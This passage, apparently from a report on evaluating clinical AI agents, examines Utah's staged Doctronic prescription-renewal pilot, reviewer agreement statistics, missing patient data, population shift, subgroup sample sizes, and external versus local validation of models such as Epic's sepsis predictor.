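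If both physicians read every case separately, evaluators can use the overlap in the errors they find to estimate how many both missed. Suppose one finds 20 errors and the other finds 15, with 10 in common. The second physician found half of the first one's errors, so the 15 are probably about half of the total. That suggests there are about 30 errors, of which the physicians found 25 and both missed 5. The estimate will be too low if they tend to miss the same errors, and evaluators can't make it if the second physician sees only the cases the first objected to.

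Doctors sometimes disagree without either having made a mistake. One may renew lisinopril based on a 14-month-old potassium test while another insists on a new test, and both may be practising acceptable medicine. Adding reviewers can show how common each view is, but determining which is safer requires data on patients' outcomes.

### Harm that appears later or elsewhere

Outcomes are hard to collect because a reviewer usually reads the case within hours or days. If the woman on lisinopril and spironolactone develops a dangerous heart rhythm two weeks later, she may go to a hospital whose staff don't know that an agent renewed her prescription. They will treat her high potassium, and the renewal will still be listed as correct in the agent's statistics.

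Reviewers also cannot detect an error if the record omits the evidence for it. Suppose they catch 80% of the errors detectable from the record, but half of all dangerous errors depend on a fact that it omits. Their overall sensitivity is then about 40%, and 250 renewals without a detected error give an upper bound of 3% on the dangerous error rate, instead of 1.2%.

### AI models as reviewers

Language models can read every encounter, but physicians usually have time only for a sample. If 100,000 renewals contained 100 errors, a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99% would flag 1,079 renewals. Physicians would find up to 80 errors by reading only those, compared with about 10 errors if they read a random sample of 10,000 renewals.

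Like an AI supervisor, though, a reviewing model may miss the same problems as the agent, and it can't detect an abnormal blood test that the agent never retrieved. To learn what the model misses, physicians have to read some of the cases it passed, and in this example they would read nearly 5,000 of them for each error they found. Models are unreliable at giving general scores, so a specific question such as "Did the agent ask about new medicines?" works better than "Was this renewal safe?"

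### How Utah releases agents in stages

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend a state rule for one company for a limited time to study a new use of AI. Its first medical partner was Doctronic, a company whose chatbot answers health questions. They signed an agreement in October 2025, and the prescription renewal service opened to patients around the turn of the year. It covers about 190 drugs, including lisinopril, and a renewal costs the patient $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

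According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the agent confirms the patient's identity, asks about prescriptions and medical history, and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it can send the renewal to a pharmacy. Otherwise, it passes the patient to a doctor. It cannot start a new drug or change a dose.

Published accounts conflict on how closely physicians supervise the AI. Fortune (2026) reported in January that AI was prescribing with "no doctor required", while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says that the company will check 10% of cases in the second phase. The signed agreement, which the state published as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), is stricter than either account. Physicians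 must review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy, and every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it has gone there. They may switch to a monthly sample of 5% to 10% only after that.

The agreement originally applied the limit of 250 to all drugs together. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state has since amended it so that each group of medications needs its own 250 filled prescriptions before moving to the second phase. The office must still approve the move.

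The new rule is better than the original. Under the original, 250 patients renewing mostly allergy and blood-pressure tablets could have qualified the agent to renew blood thinners, even if physicians had reviewed hardly any blood-thinner renewals. But the new rule counts prescriptions instead of patients. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription, so 250 prescriptions may come from far fewer than 250 patients.

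Legion Health, a psychiatry clinic, has a narrower agreement for drugs such as common antidepressants. Its agent must pass a patient to a clinician if it finds signs of suicidal thoughts, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*. A third company, Nolla Health, has permission to diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams for it.

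| Pilot | Review before the prescription goes out | Review afterwards | Long-term review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | All renewals, now for 250 prescriptions per medication group | All renewals for the next 1,000 patients | 5% to 10% each month |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests, with over 98% agreement | Next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement | Random sample each month |
| Nolla Health | Two physicians approve every prescription, with at least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops | Weekly | At least 10% each month |

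Legion's thresholds come from a summary by the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's original agreement lists the agent's agreement with physicians as a benchmark but sets no number, so it is unclear what result would have counted as failure. The document also provides for a language model to review all patient interactions, alongside the physicians' reviews. A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that forces the agent to hand over to a human.

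### What an agent shows by passing

Even a perfect record in these stages would rule out only fairly common errors. By the rule of three, 250 cases without a failure put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at 1.2%. The table shows how often an agent would get through the stages without making a severe error, so that even reviewers who recognise every such error would find none.

| True rate of severe error | Chance of none in 250 cases | Chance of none in 1,250 cases |
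|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8% | less than 0.001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 78% | 29% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% | 88% |

The stages are therefore good at stopping a very bad agent early, when physicians still check each renewal before a patient can take the drug. But an agent that would seriously harm 1 in 10,000 patients would usually pass.

Legion's agent can pass the first stage with four disagreements in 250 requests, which is compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to 3.6%. It can pass the second with nine in 1,000, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 1.6%. Nolla allows no missed hard stops, but therigor of that requirement depends on how many patients trigger one. If only 15 of 300 patients do, an agent that catches all 15 could still have a true miss rate of up to 18%.

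These are bounds on the rate of disagreement, which can be higher or lower than the rate of harm. An agent may often disagree with its reviewers because it recommends fewer blood tests, yet injure nobody. It may also injure patients while agreeing with its reviewers every time, if they all make the same mistake.

Doctronic's own research shows that physicians' answers can be uncertain. In its proposal to the state, the company cites a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which its system and the clinicians chose the same top diagnosis 81% of the time. When they differed, expert reviewers preferred the system's answer in 36.1% of cases. A simple agreement score would have counted those cases against the system.

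The state has tried to address this by looking at how serious each disagreement is. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the disagreements ranged from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk" on a published scale. Doctronic did the ratings. They are more useful than a percentage alone, but they cover only the cases in which a reviewer noticed something.

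### Doctronic's results so far

Results from the first five months appeared in May 2026. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. The first reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as confirmatory laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician then looked at those cases, and for 97% of the recommended renewals at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate. For every 1,000 requests, that works out to:

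| Agent's decision | Physicians' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| Renew | Neither agreed | 22 |
| Refer to a physician | Referral appropriate | 193 |
| Refer to a physician | Referral overly cautious | 87 |

The 97% figure comes from counting a renewal against the agent only if both physicians object, which is the most lenient way to combine their opinions. A rate of 97% would meet Nolla's 95% threshold but not Legion's 98%, while 91% would meet neither.

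The second physicians overruled about two-thirds of the first physicians' objections. Either most of the objections were unnecessary or the second physicians were too lenient, and the published percentages don't show which. The second physicians did not look at renewals that the first had approved, so the results give no estimate of how many errors the first physicians missed.

Even the 91% should be compared with a baseline. If physicians would have renewed the prescription in every case where they called the agent overly cautious, they favoured renewal in about 742 of 1,000 requests. An agent that approved every request would then have agreed with the first physician 74% of the time. Doctronic's agent agreed in about 85% of all cases, counting its referrals. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The agent is clearly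 doing more than approving every request, but it matches the physicians less closely than the headline percentages suggest.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides for the state's medical board report that clinicians agreed with the agent as often as with each other. This is encouraging, but equal rates of disagreement can carry different risks for patients. Suppose two physicians disagree in 9% of cases, always about whether to order an extra blood test. An agent could also disagree with them in 9% of cases, but about blood tests in 8% of cases and about renewing a drug that would injure the patient in 1% of cases.

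The cautious referrals may also leave some patients without their tablets. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The state welcomes caution in a new system and is in no hurry to reduce it. If Doctronic changes the agent's threshold, the newly approved cases will be ones that the old version would have referred as doubtful, so the earlier agreement rate may not apply to them.

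Doctronic gave the state more recent figures, covering January to September 2026. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and published them with the radio station KUER in October. Patients made 2,317 requests and the AI completed fewer than 600, Nonalgorithmic reports. That is about a quarter at most, far below the 72% it recommended for renewal in the first five months. The 72% may leave out patients who gave up or failed an early check, but the published accounts do not explain the difference.

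Reviewers flagged safety concerns in 13 renewals where both physicians disagreed with the AI. If all 13 were among the completed renewals, they make up more than 2% of that group. If each physician independently noticed 80% of such problems, this would suggest about 20 in total. The 13 patients would not necessarily have come to harm, but in the second phase, renewals like theirs would reach the pharmacy before a physician saw them.

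Doctronic has also said that there were no adverse events. With fewer than 600 completed renewals, the upper bound on their rate is at least 1 in 200, even if the company would have heard about every one. At the pace of the first nine months, the agent would take more than 37 years to complete the 30,000 renewals needed to support an upper bound of 1 in 10,000. Doctronic's agreement requires it to report adverse outcomes of which it "becomes aware", to review clinical outcomes once a year and, in the third phase, to survey customers about their satisfaction. The agreement doesn't specify how the company should find out about a patient who went to hospital.

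### The dispute with the medical board

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The signatories objected that they had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. They also argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every refill, because patients may otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The consumer group Public Citizen made a similar case in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), pointing to overdue laboratory work and newly added medicines.

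The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that physicians were still approving every renewal, that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, and that the state could modify or cancel it. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that the Department of Commerce said in a separate statement that the board's concerns appeared to be "rooted in misperceptions" and that state law did not require officials to consult the board.

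The reply is a good answer to the concern that the pilot was already putting patients at risk, but physicians' prior approval will no longer protect patients in the later phases. The board had also complained that nobody consulted it, and officials promised to involve it more in vetting and overseeing pilots. In May, the board voted unanimously to ratify its letter, and the two sides have since formed a joint working group. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a more specific worry from its chair, Alan Smith, that the AI can be only as good as the information it receives and that patients may leave out part of their history, deliberately or not.

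### Information the agent does not have

Smith's concern also applies to the reviews. The physicians judged whether each renewal was appropriate given the information the AI had gathered. If that information didn't show that a patient's kidneys were failing, a physician could agree with the AI's decision to renew and both would be wrong. When first reviewers objected, they often seem to have wanted data the AI had not gathered, such as laboratory results.

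In August 2026, Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues noted in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that nothing in the public materials shows that Doctronic's agent can see laboratory results or physicians' notes. Nonalgorithmic quotes their conclusion: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." For example, a rule that refers every patient with high potassium to a doctor is useless if the agent never receives the potassium result. The agent asks patients whether they have had the appropriate blood tests, but a patient may not remember or may never have heard the result.

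The state had largely accepted the premise three months earlier. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that the pharmacy database records which drugs patients have received, but does not reliably include laboratory results, vital signs, new diagnoses or hospital discharge notes. It also acknowledges that this information matters most in chronic disease care, which the pilot covers. In the lisinopril case, the database might well show the spironolactone, since a pharmacy dispensed it, but not the patient's potassium level.

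Even so, officials decided not to require access to medical records. They recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video visit, and document why any patients decline. An estimated 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so a strict rule could exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help. Officials also pointed out that other prescribers often work without full records. Utah pharmacists, for instance, can already dispense an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without a prescriber's approval.

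That comparison is partly fair, although officials acknowledged that a pharmacist may know the patient and can talk to them face to face. Officials also argued, less convincingly, that full records would add little safety because the drug list already excludes medicines that require routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes the thyroid drug levothyroxine and the heart-failure drug sacubitril-valsartan, and doctors need blood tests to use either safely. In the same memo, officials describe kidney tests as relevant for metformin, which is also on the list, and propose requiring a blood test for patients taking the diuretic chlorthalidone.

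They proposed other safeguards for the riskier drugs, such as asking about bleeding before each refill of a blood thinner. The state has since removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital, a headache medicine, from the list. Changes like these reduce the number of patients for whom missing information is dangerous, but they do not help reviewers notice when it is missing.

### New pilots and outside evaluators

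*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the programme had added another refill service, from August AI, and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. The state also lists Expect Fitness, whose agent assesses patients and delivers physiotherapy exercises.

Supervision has become stricter for the pilots that diagnose and treat. A company must report a severe adverse event to the regulators within 24 hours and then return to physician review of every case. According to the state's *Frequently Asked Questions*, independent auditing firms and academic organisations also examine de-identified decision logs and test the agents' safeguards. New proposals will go to outside evaluators before approval.

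Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, criticized the pilot early on. *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, a summary of her commentary from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, notes that there was little information on how well Doctronic's system worked and no plan for an independent evaluation. An independent evaluation now under way partly answers this criticism, but according to Nonalgorithmic it relies on ten volunteer clinicians and not an official auditor.

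Those clinicians could learn the most by reading renewals that Doctronic's physicians approved, without knowing what the physicians or the agent had decided. This would give the first independent estimate of how many errors the company's reviewers miss. If patients consented and the two health systems allowed it, evaluators could also check the renewals against hospital records, including potassium levels and emergency visits that neither the agent nor its reviewers saw. The pilots cannot simply pool their cases for a larger sample, because each company has its own agent, drugs and patients.

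## Whether results carry over to other patients and hospitals

The Utah renewals provide evidence only about adults in one state who ask a chatbot for a refill. A Mississippi hospital that wanted to use the same agent might have older, sicker patients and keep their records in a different system. Any such difference between where developers tested an agent and where a hospital uses it is a population shift, which can raise the harm rate even if the agent stays the same.

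### How populations differ

Hospitals that nominally accept the same kind of patient can see very different people. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of women with ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries. In the nine largest centres, the patients' average age ranged from 43 to 56. The tumour was malignant in 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres and in 10% elsewhere.

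A difference in prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease, changes what an alarm means. Suppose an agent detects 90% of patients with a disease and correctly clears 90% of those without it. Among 1,000 patients, the results would be:

| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 10 |
| True alarms | 90 | 9 |
| False alarms | 90 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 50% | 8% |

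Clinicians at the second hospital would find that eleven of every twelve alarms are false, and might start to ignore them.

The relation between a finding and a disease can also change. *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning* (Futoma, Simons and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of pneumonia patients with asthma, who died less often than those without it because they received more intensive care. A model trained on these patients' records could learn that asthma is a sign of low risk, which would be dangerous at a hospital that gives such patients no extra care.

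Some models rely on features unrelated to the body. Van Calster and colleagues cite one that was used to detect hip fractures in X-rays. Its area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it ranks a random patient with a fracture above one without, was 0.78, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When researchers matched patients on age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched details such as the scanner and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52. The model had apparently learned patterns in which patients are sent to which scanner.

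An agent's results can also vary between hospitals because their tools, records and workflow differ. In the lisinopril case, one hospital's record might include prescriptions from other clinics while another's does not, so the same agent would see the spironolactone at the first and miss it at the second. A similar problem affects the model that Epic, a large American supplier of record systems, provides for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The current version gives unreliable scores in the first hour if no blood count is available. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) excluded 9.8% of sepsis cases at one health system for this reason and 30.1% at another. That gap reflects workflow as much as patients, because hospitals differ in how quickly they draw and process blood.

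Differences in how clinicians record data can be mistaken for differences between patients. In a second study of ovarian tumours that Van Calster and colleagues cite, the share of patients recorded as taking hormonal therapy ranged from about 0% to 20%, depending on the clinician. A later survey found that clinicians who reported high rates had asked about it more thoroughly, and that clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (2022) states more generally that comparing the distributions of recorded data cannot show where such an error or bias comes from.

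### Reweighting results for a new hospital

If testers know how the patient mix differs, they can adjust for it with the same arithmetic that corrects an enriched test set:

*target harm rate = sum over patient types of (harm rate in that type × its share of the target population)*

Suppose a prescribing agent causes severe harm at these rates:

| Patients | Severe harms per 100,000 encounters | Share at tested hospital | Share at new hospital |
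|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65, healthy kidneys | 1 | 80% | 50% |
| 65 or over, healthy kidneys | 5 | 15% | 30% |
| Weak kidneys | 100 | 5% | 20% |
| **All patients** | | **6.6 per 100,000** | **22 per 100,000** |

The agent causes severe harm in about 1 in 15,000 encounters at the tested hospital, which is within the limit of 1 in 10,000. At the new hospital the rate is about 1 in 4,500, only because more patients there have weak kidneys.

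Testers usually have only upper bounds on these rates. If they saw no severe harm in 30,000 encounters at the tested hospital, they can claim a rate below 1 in 10,000 there. But only 1,500 of those encounters involved patients with weak kidneys, so the upper bound for that group is 1 in 500. These patients make up a fifth of encounters at the new hospital, so the upper bound there is 1 in 2,500, four times as high as at the tested hospital.

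The formula can't estimate harm for types of patient who were absent from the test. If 2% of the new hospital's patients are on dialysis and the tested hospital had none, testers have no harm rate to enter for them. A rate of 1 in 100 in this group would add 20 severe harms per 100,000 encounters and nearly double the total.

Reweighting also fails when patients with similar records differ in ways that nobody recorded. Patients at the tested hospital might fill their prescriptions at local pharmacies, where staff know their other medicines and stop nine in ten dangerous orders. If the new hospital's patients use a mail-order service that stops only half, five times as many dangerous orders would reach them. Every row of the table would be wrong by a factor of five, and the error would not appear in the agent's logs.

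Some evidence suggests that reweighting would solve only part of the problem. Van Calster and colleagues cite a test of 104 models for predicting heart disease, whose median AUC fell from 0.76 in the data used to build them to 0.64 in new patients. Adjusting for patient characteristics raised the median only to 0.68, so the recorded patient mix explained about a third of the fall. Unrecorded differences can explain only part of the rest, because models usually look better than they are on the data used to build them.

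### Why subgroups multiply the sample

Even within a single hospital, an agent can also have a low overall rate of severe harm and still be dangerous for one group of patients. If 5% of its encounters are with patients who speak little English, and 1 in 500 of those encounters leads to severe harm, this adds only 1 in 10,000 to the overall rate.

By the rule of three, testers need about 3,000 encounters without a severe harm to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 in one group. Splitting patients by five age bands, two sexes and healthy or weak kidneys makes twenty groups, which together need about 60,000 encounters. Adding three languages makes sixty groups, which need about 180,000. These totals assume groups of equal size. If the smallest group makes up 1% of patients and testers enroll patients as they arrive, they need about 300,000 encounters before that group reaches 3,000.

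A very safe agent would still probably fail such a test. If its true harm rate were 1 in 10,000 in every group, a tenth of the limit, it would cause an average of six severe harms in 60,000 encounters, and its chance of causing none would be about 1 in 400.

A hospital could respond by using the agent only for the groups in which it passes, but the agent could pass in some groups by luck. If all twenty groups had a harm rate exactly at the limit, the agent would have a 64% chance of passing in at least one. To keep that chance below 5%, testers would need about 6,000 encounters without harm per group, or 120,000 in all.

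### Borrowing strength between groups

Hierarchical models reduce these numbers by assuming that groups have something in common. Each group has its own error rate, but the model treats all the rates as draws from one distribution, which it estimates from the groups together. A simple version for rare errors is:

*estimated rate in a group = (errors in the group + a) ÷ (encounters in the group + b)*

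Here a ÷ b is the average rate across groups, and b is larger when the groups' rates are more alike. Suppose clinics send wrong orders in 1 of 1,000 encounters on average, and the variation between clinics implies that a is 2 and b is 2,000. A small clinic with 2 wrong orders in 500 encounters has a raw rate of 4 in 1,000, but the model's estimate is 1.6 in 1,000. A large clinic with 80 wrong orders in 20,000 encounters has the same raw rate, but the model's estimate is 3.7 in 1,000, because with so many encounters the clinic's own rate gets much more weight than the average.

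This model helps most with small groups that have no errors. Using only its own data, a clinic with 500 error-free encounters can rule out only error rates above 1 in 167. With the model, it can rule out rates above about 1 in 530, which would otherwise take about three times as many encounters.

That gain depends on the clinic being typical of the group of clinics. Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability, meaning that there is no reason beforehand to expect one group's rate to be higher than another's. Dialysis patients violate it, and so does the one clinic whose record system omits outside prescriptions. The model will pull their estimates towards a reassuring average unless the analyst includes the difference as a variable. The shape of the assumed distribution also matters, because if it clusters all clinics near the average, the model will give little weight to the first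 signs of an outlier.

If no group has recorded a severe harm, the data contain no information about how much the groups differ. The developer then has to choose b, which raises the same problem as choosing a prior.

Hierarchical models are more reliable when events are common, and they can show how poorly an average predicts the result at the next hospital. Van Calster and colleagues report results for a model that predicted deaths from COVID-19, tested on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. On average, the number of deaths was 65% of what the model predicted. But the 95% prediction interval for a new group ran from 23% to 189%, so a hospital that adopted the model might see anywhere from about a quarter of the predicted number of deaths to nearly twice that number.

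### Epic's sepsis model in other hospitals

The first version of Epic's sepsis model is a well-known case of medical AI results failing to carry over to a new hospital. Hundreds of US hospitals were already using the model when *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays. At the alert threshold studied, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%), even though it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only about 12% of those alerts were for patients who had sepsis. The model identified just 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated with antibiotics in time.

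The AUC was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026). That review pooled three outside studies and found an average AUC of 0.65, with heterogeneity of 99.7%. This means almost all the variation between results reflected real differences rather than chance. Across published validations, the AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026).

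The gap between 0.63 and Epic's own figures is partly due to different definitions of sepsis onset, not just different patients. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise. A model can seem to fail at a new hospital partly because the new evaluators use a different, and possibly better, reference standard.

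Epic released a second version in 2022 that hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong and colleagues' 2026 study tested it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems, all of which had tuned it first:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which the model catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
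| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The alert threshold is the most practical difference between the hospitals. Catching 60% of cases required a threshold of 37 at Emory but one as low as 14 at Michigan, so Michigan would catch fewer cases if it copied Emory's threshold. Local tuning evidently did not make the scores comparable across hospitals.

The simple prevalence calculation would also have misled a hospital in this case. Sepsis was rarest at MetroHealth, so the calculation would predict the highest share of false alarms there, yet a flagged patient was more likely to have sepsis at MetroHealth than at Michigan. Patients without sepsis were easier to recognise at MetroHealth, where 96% were correctly left unflagged, compared with 83% at Michigan. Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis is harder to predict in complex patients at referral hospitals and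 when the infection begins during a hospital stay. The calculation holds only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and they often change when the patients do.

The new version beat the old one at all four systems, so a comparison between two versions may transfer better than either version's score. The researchers also compared performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Performance varied with how common sepsis was in each group, but they saw no other major differences.

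### Schizophrenia trials

A psychiatry study provides a cleaner test because more of the setting was held constant. *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) used data from five international trials of antipsychotic drugs with 1,513 patients. The trials used the same symptom scale and collected similar data. The researchers used 217 variables to try to predict which patients would be in remission after four weeks. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.5 for guessing.

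| How they tested the models | Average balanced accuracy | Results above chance |
|---|---|---|
| On the patients used to build the model | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| On held-out patients from the same trial | 0.60 | 3 of 5 |
| On patients from another trial | 0.54 | 3 of 20 |
| Built on four trials, tested on the fifth | 0.54 | 2 of 5 |

Chekroud and colleagues offer three explanations for why results carried over poorly between trials: the patients may have differed too much, the trials may not have collected the right data, or outcomes may depend heavily on context. They found little evidence that results carried over even between the most similar trials.

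Two-thirds of the fall, from 0.72 to 0.60, occurred within the trial used to build each model. This part is overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training data, and it is unsurprising with 217 variables and as few as 99 patients in a trial. The smaller drop, from 0.60 to 0.54, occurred when the models were applied to another trial. The study is therefore strong evidence against trusting a result from the data used to build a model, but weaker evidence about how much a good model's performance would fall in a new hospital, since these models were not very good to begin with.

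### Evidence on language models and agents

Agents built on foundation models might carry over to new hospitals better than these predictors, because they aren't trained on one hospital's records alone and a developer can describe a local antibiotic policy to them in plain words. But few studies have tested this. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists 19 systems described as agentic or agent-assisted, and names an external group of patients for only two. One of these, which assesses kidney transplant biopsies, used 15,000 biopsies from an American health system and 1,200 from an Australian study.

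A careful recent study shows that performance can fall considerably even within the same hospital. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) built an agent that reads the notes of cancer patients on immunotherapy. It looks for six harmful immune reactions, such as inflammation of the lungs or heart, and records how severe each one is and whether the clinician blamed the treatment. The researchers scored the agent by F1, which combines the share of real events it finds with the share of its findings that are real, and is 1 for a perfect system.

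On 263 past notes, the agent scored 0.92 for detecting current reactions. The team then ran it silently on 884 new notes over three months in 2025, and it scored 0.72 for current events and 0.79 for past ones. The later scores pool three kinds of label, so they are not quite comparable with the first. The scores for correctly recording the clinician's view of the cause are more comparable, and they fell from 0.92 to 0.94 on the old notes to 0.77 on the new ones. The agent's severity grades matched human review in only 62% of the new notes.

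Gallifant and colleagues attribute the fall to a wider range of patients, new note templates and different documentation habits. They had also refined the agent's instructions using only notes about lung inflammation. A lower share of notes with real events could have contributed too, since F1 tends to fall when prevalence falls, even if sensitivity and specificity do not. The agent ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small and now old model, and a stronger one might have performed better. All phases took place within one health system, and the researchers call external validation the most important open question.

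Studies of demographic groups often use a cheaper design, in which researchers change only one detail of a written case. Gourabathina and colleagues did this with gender in their triage experiments, and the international testing exercise did much the same with language. The design isolates the effect of that detail well, but real patients from different groups can differ in several ways at once. Women with heart attacks may have different symptoms from men, and a patient who speaks Somali may have a thinner medical record and speak through an interpreter. An agent could pass all of these tests and still harm one group more often, so developers also need results from real patients in each group.

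Most of the evidence in earlier sections also comes from a single setting for each agent. ADVOCATE will test its agents in two health systems, but both are large and well equipped. The programme is meant to help places that have no cardiologist.

### General evidence or local checks

People in the field disagree about how to respond to such results. Many medical journals require developers to show that a model works on patients from elsewhere. This requirement is appealing because a national regulator authorises a product for all hospitals at once, and a vendor wants to sell the same product to all of them. Testing elsewhere can also expose a model that was right for the wrong reasons, such as one that based its predictions on which scanner took the image rather than on the bone.

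Futoma and colleagues think the demand that a model work at every hospital is often misplaced. They imagine a model that predicts a contagious bowel infection well at one hospital and badly at its rural partner, because only the first hospital has a programme to restrict antibiotics. They see no reason for the first hospital to stop using it. They believe the demand often produces models that are mediocre everywhere, and that hospitals should ask how, when and why a model works for them. They make an exception for research into the biology of disease, where local practices should not influence the findings.

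In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue that it would be surprising if a model for predicting readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, given the differences in patients and care. They want each hospital to test a model on its own past data, run it silently, tune it, and repeat the tests for as long as the model is in use.

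Van Calster and colleagues agree that no model is ever validated once and for all, but they draw a milder conclusion. They want more external studies, covering many sites, so that researchers can measure how much performance varies. They object to journals asking for a single external test, partly because developers can choose a site where the model performs well. Even good results from dozens of sites would not guarantee good performance at the next one, so they also recommend a local study before each hospital starts using a model.

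*Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* (2026), a study of predictions in intensive care, supports the local view. Simpler models carried over better between hospitals than complex ones, and simple models trained on a hospital's own data often beat complex models from outside.

The main objection is the expense. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Got cash for the AI babysitter?*, auditing two models at Stanford took eight to ten months and 115 hours of work. At that rate, checking twenty models once would take about 1,150 hours. Computing is a small part of the expense. Gallifant and colleagues paid about $18.50 to run their agent on 884 notes, but their research staff needed a median of seven minutes to label one note by hand, or about 105 hours for all 884.

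Wealthy hospitals can afford local validation more easily than poor ones. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (2026) cites a survey in which 61% of US hospitals with predictive models had checked the models' accuracy locally and 44% had checked for bias. Rural hospitals and those in deprived areas were less likely to have done so. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* (2025) reports that rural sites often lack the staff, money and patient numbers to validate AI. A rule that accepts only local validation could therefore leave these hospitals without agents or with unchecked ones.

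For rare harms, the number of patients limits local validation more than money does, and more funding does not remove that limit. A small hospital with 20 encounters a day would need about four years to collect 30,000. If it tunes the agent to its own patients, encounters from other hospitals become weaker evidence about its version, so local tuning makes pooling data harder for the hospitals that need it most. Advocates of local validation mostly have in mind models that predict common events, for which a few hundred cases can be enough.

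A local check is still worth doing because it can detect frequent failures. The same small hospital could run an agent silently on 300 encounters in 15 days. If reviewers found no dangerous order, the hospital could rule out a rate above about 1 in 100. The run would also catch a broken connection to the pharmacy or a record system the agent cannot read properly. Before running the agent, the hospital can also compare its patients and records with those in the original study. If half of its patients on lisinopril have had no potassium test in the past year, a search of the laboratory system will show this in an afternoon.

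## Detecting drift after deployment

Drift is any change in an agent's behaviour or performance after deployment, whatever its cause. A hospital that checks an agent in March learns how it performed on that month's patients with that month's version of the foundation model, and both may have changed by June. Monitoring can reveal a rise in frequent errors within weeks, but a hospital may need years to notice that a rare harm has become twice as common.

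### What makes an agent drift

In early 2020, the mix of patients in American hospitals changed abruptly. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from Epic's sepsis model before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Alerts rose by 43%, from 953 a day three weeks before that case to 1,363 a day three weeks after it, even though the number of patients fell by 35%. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

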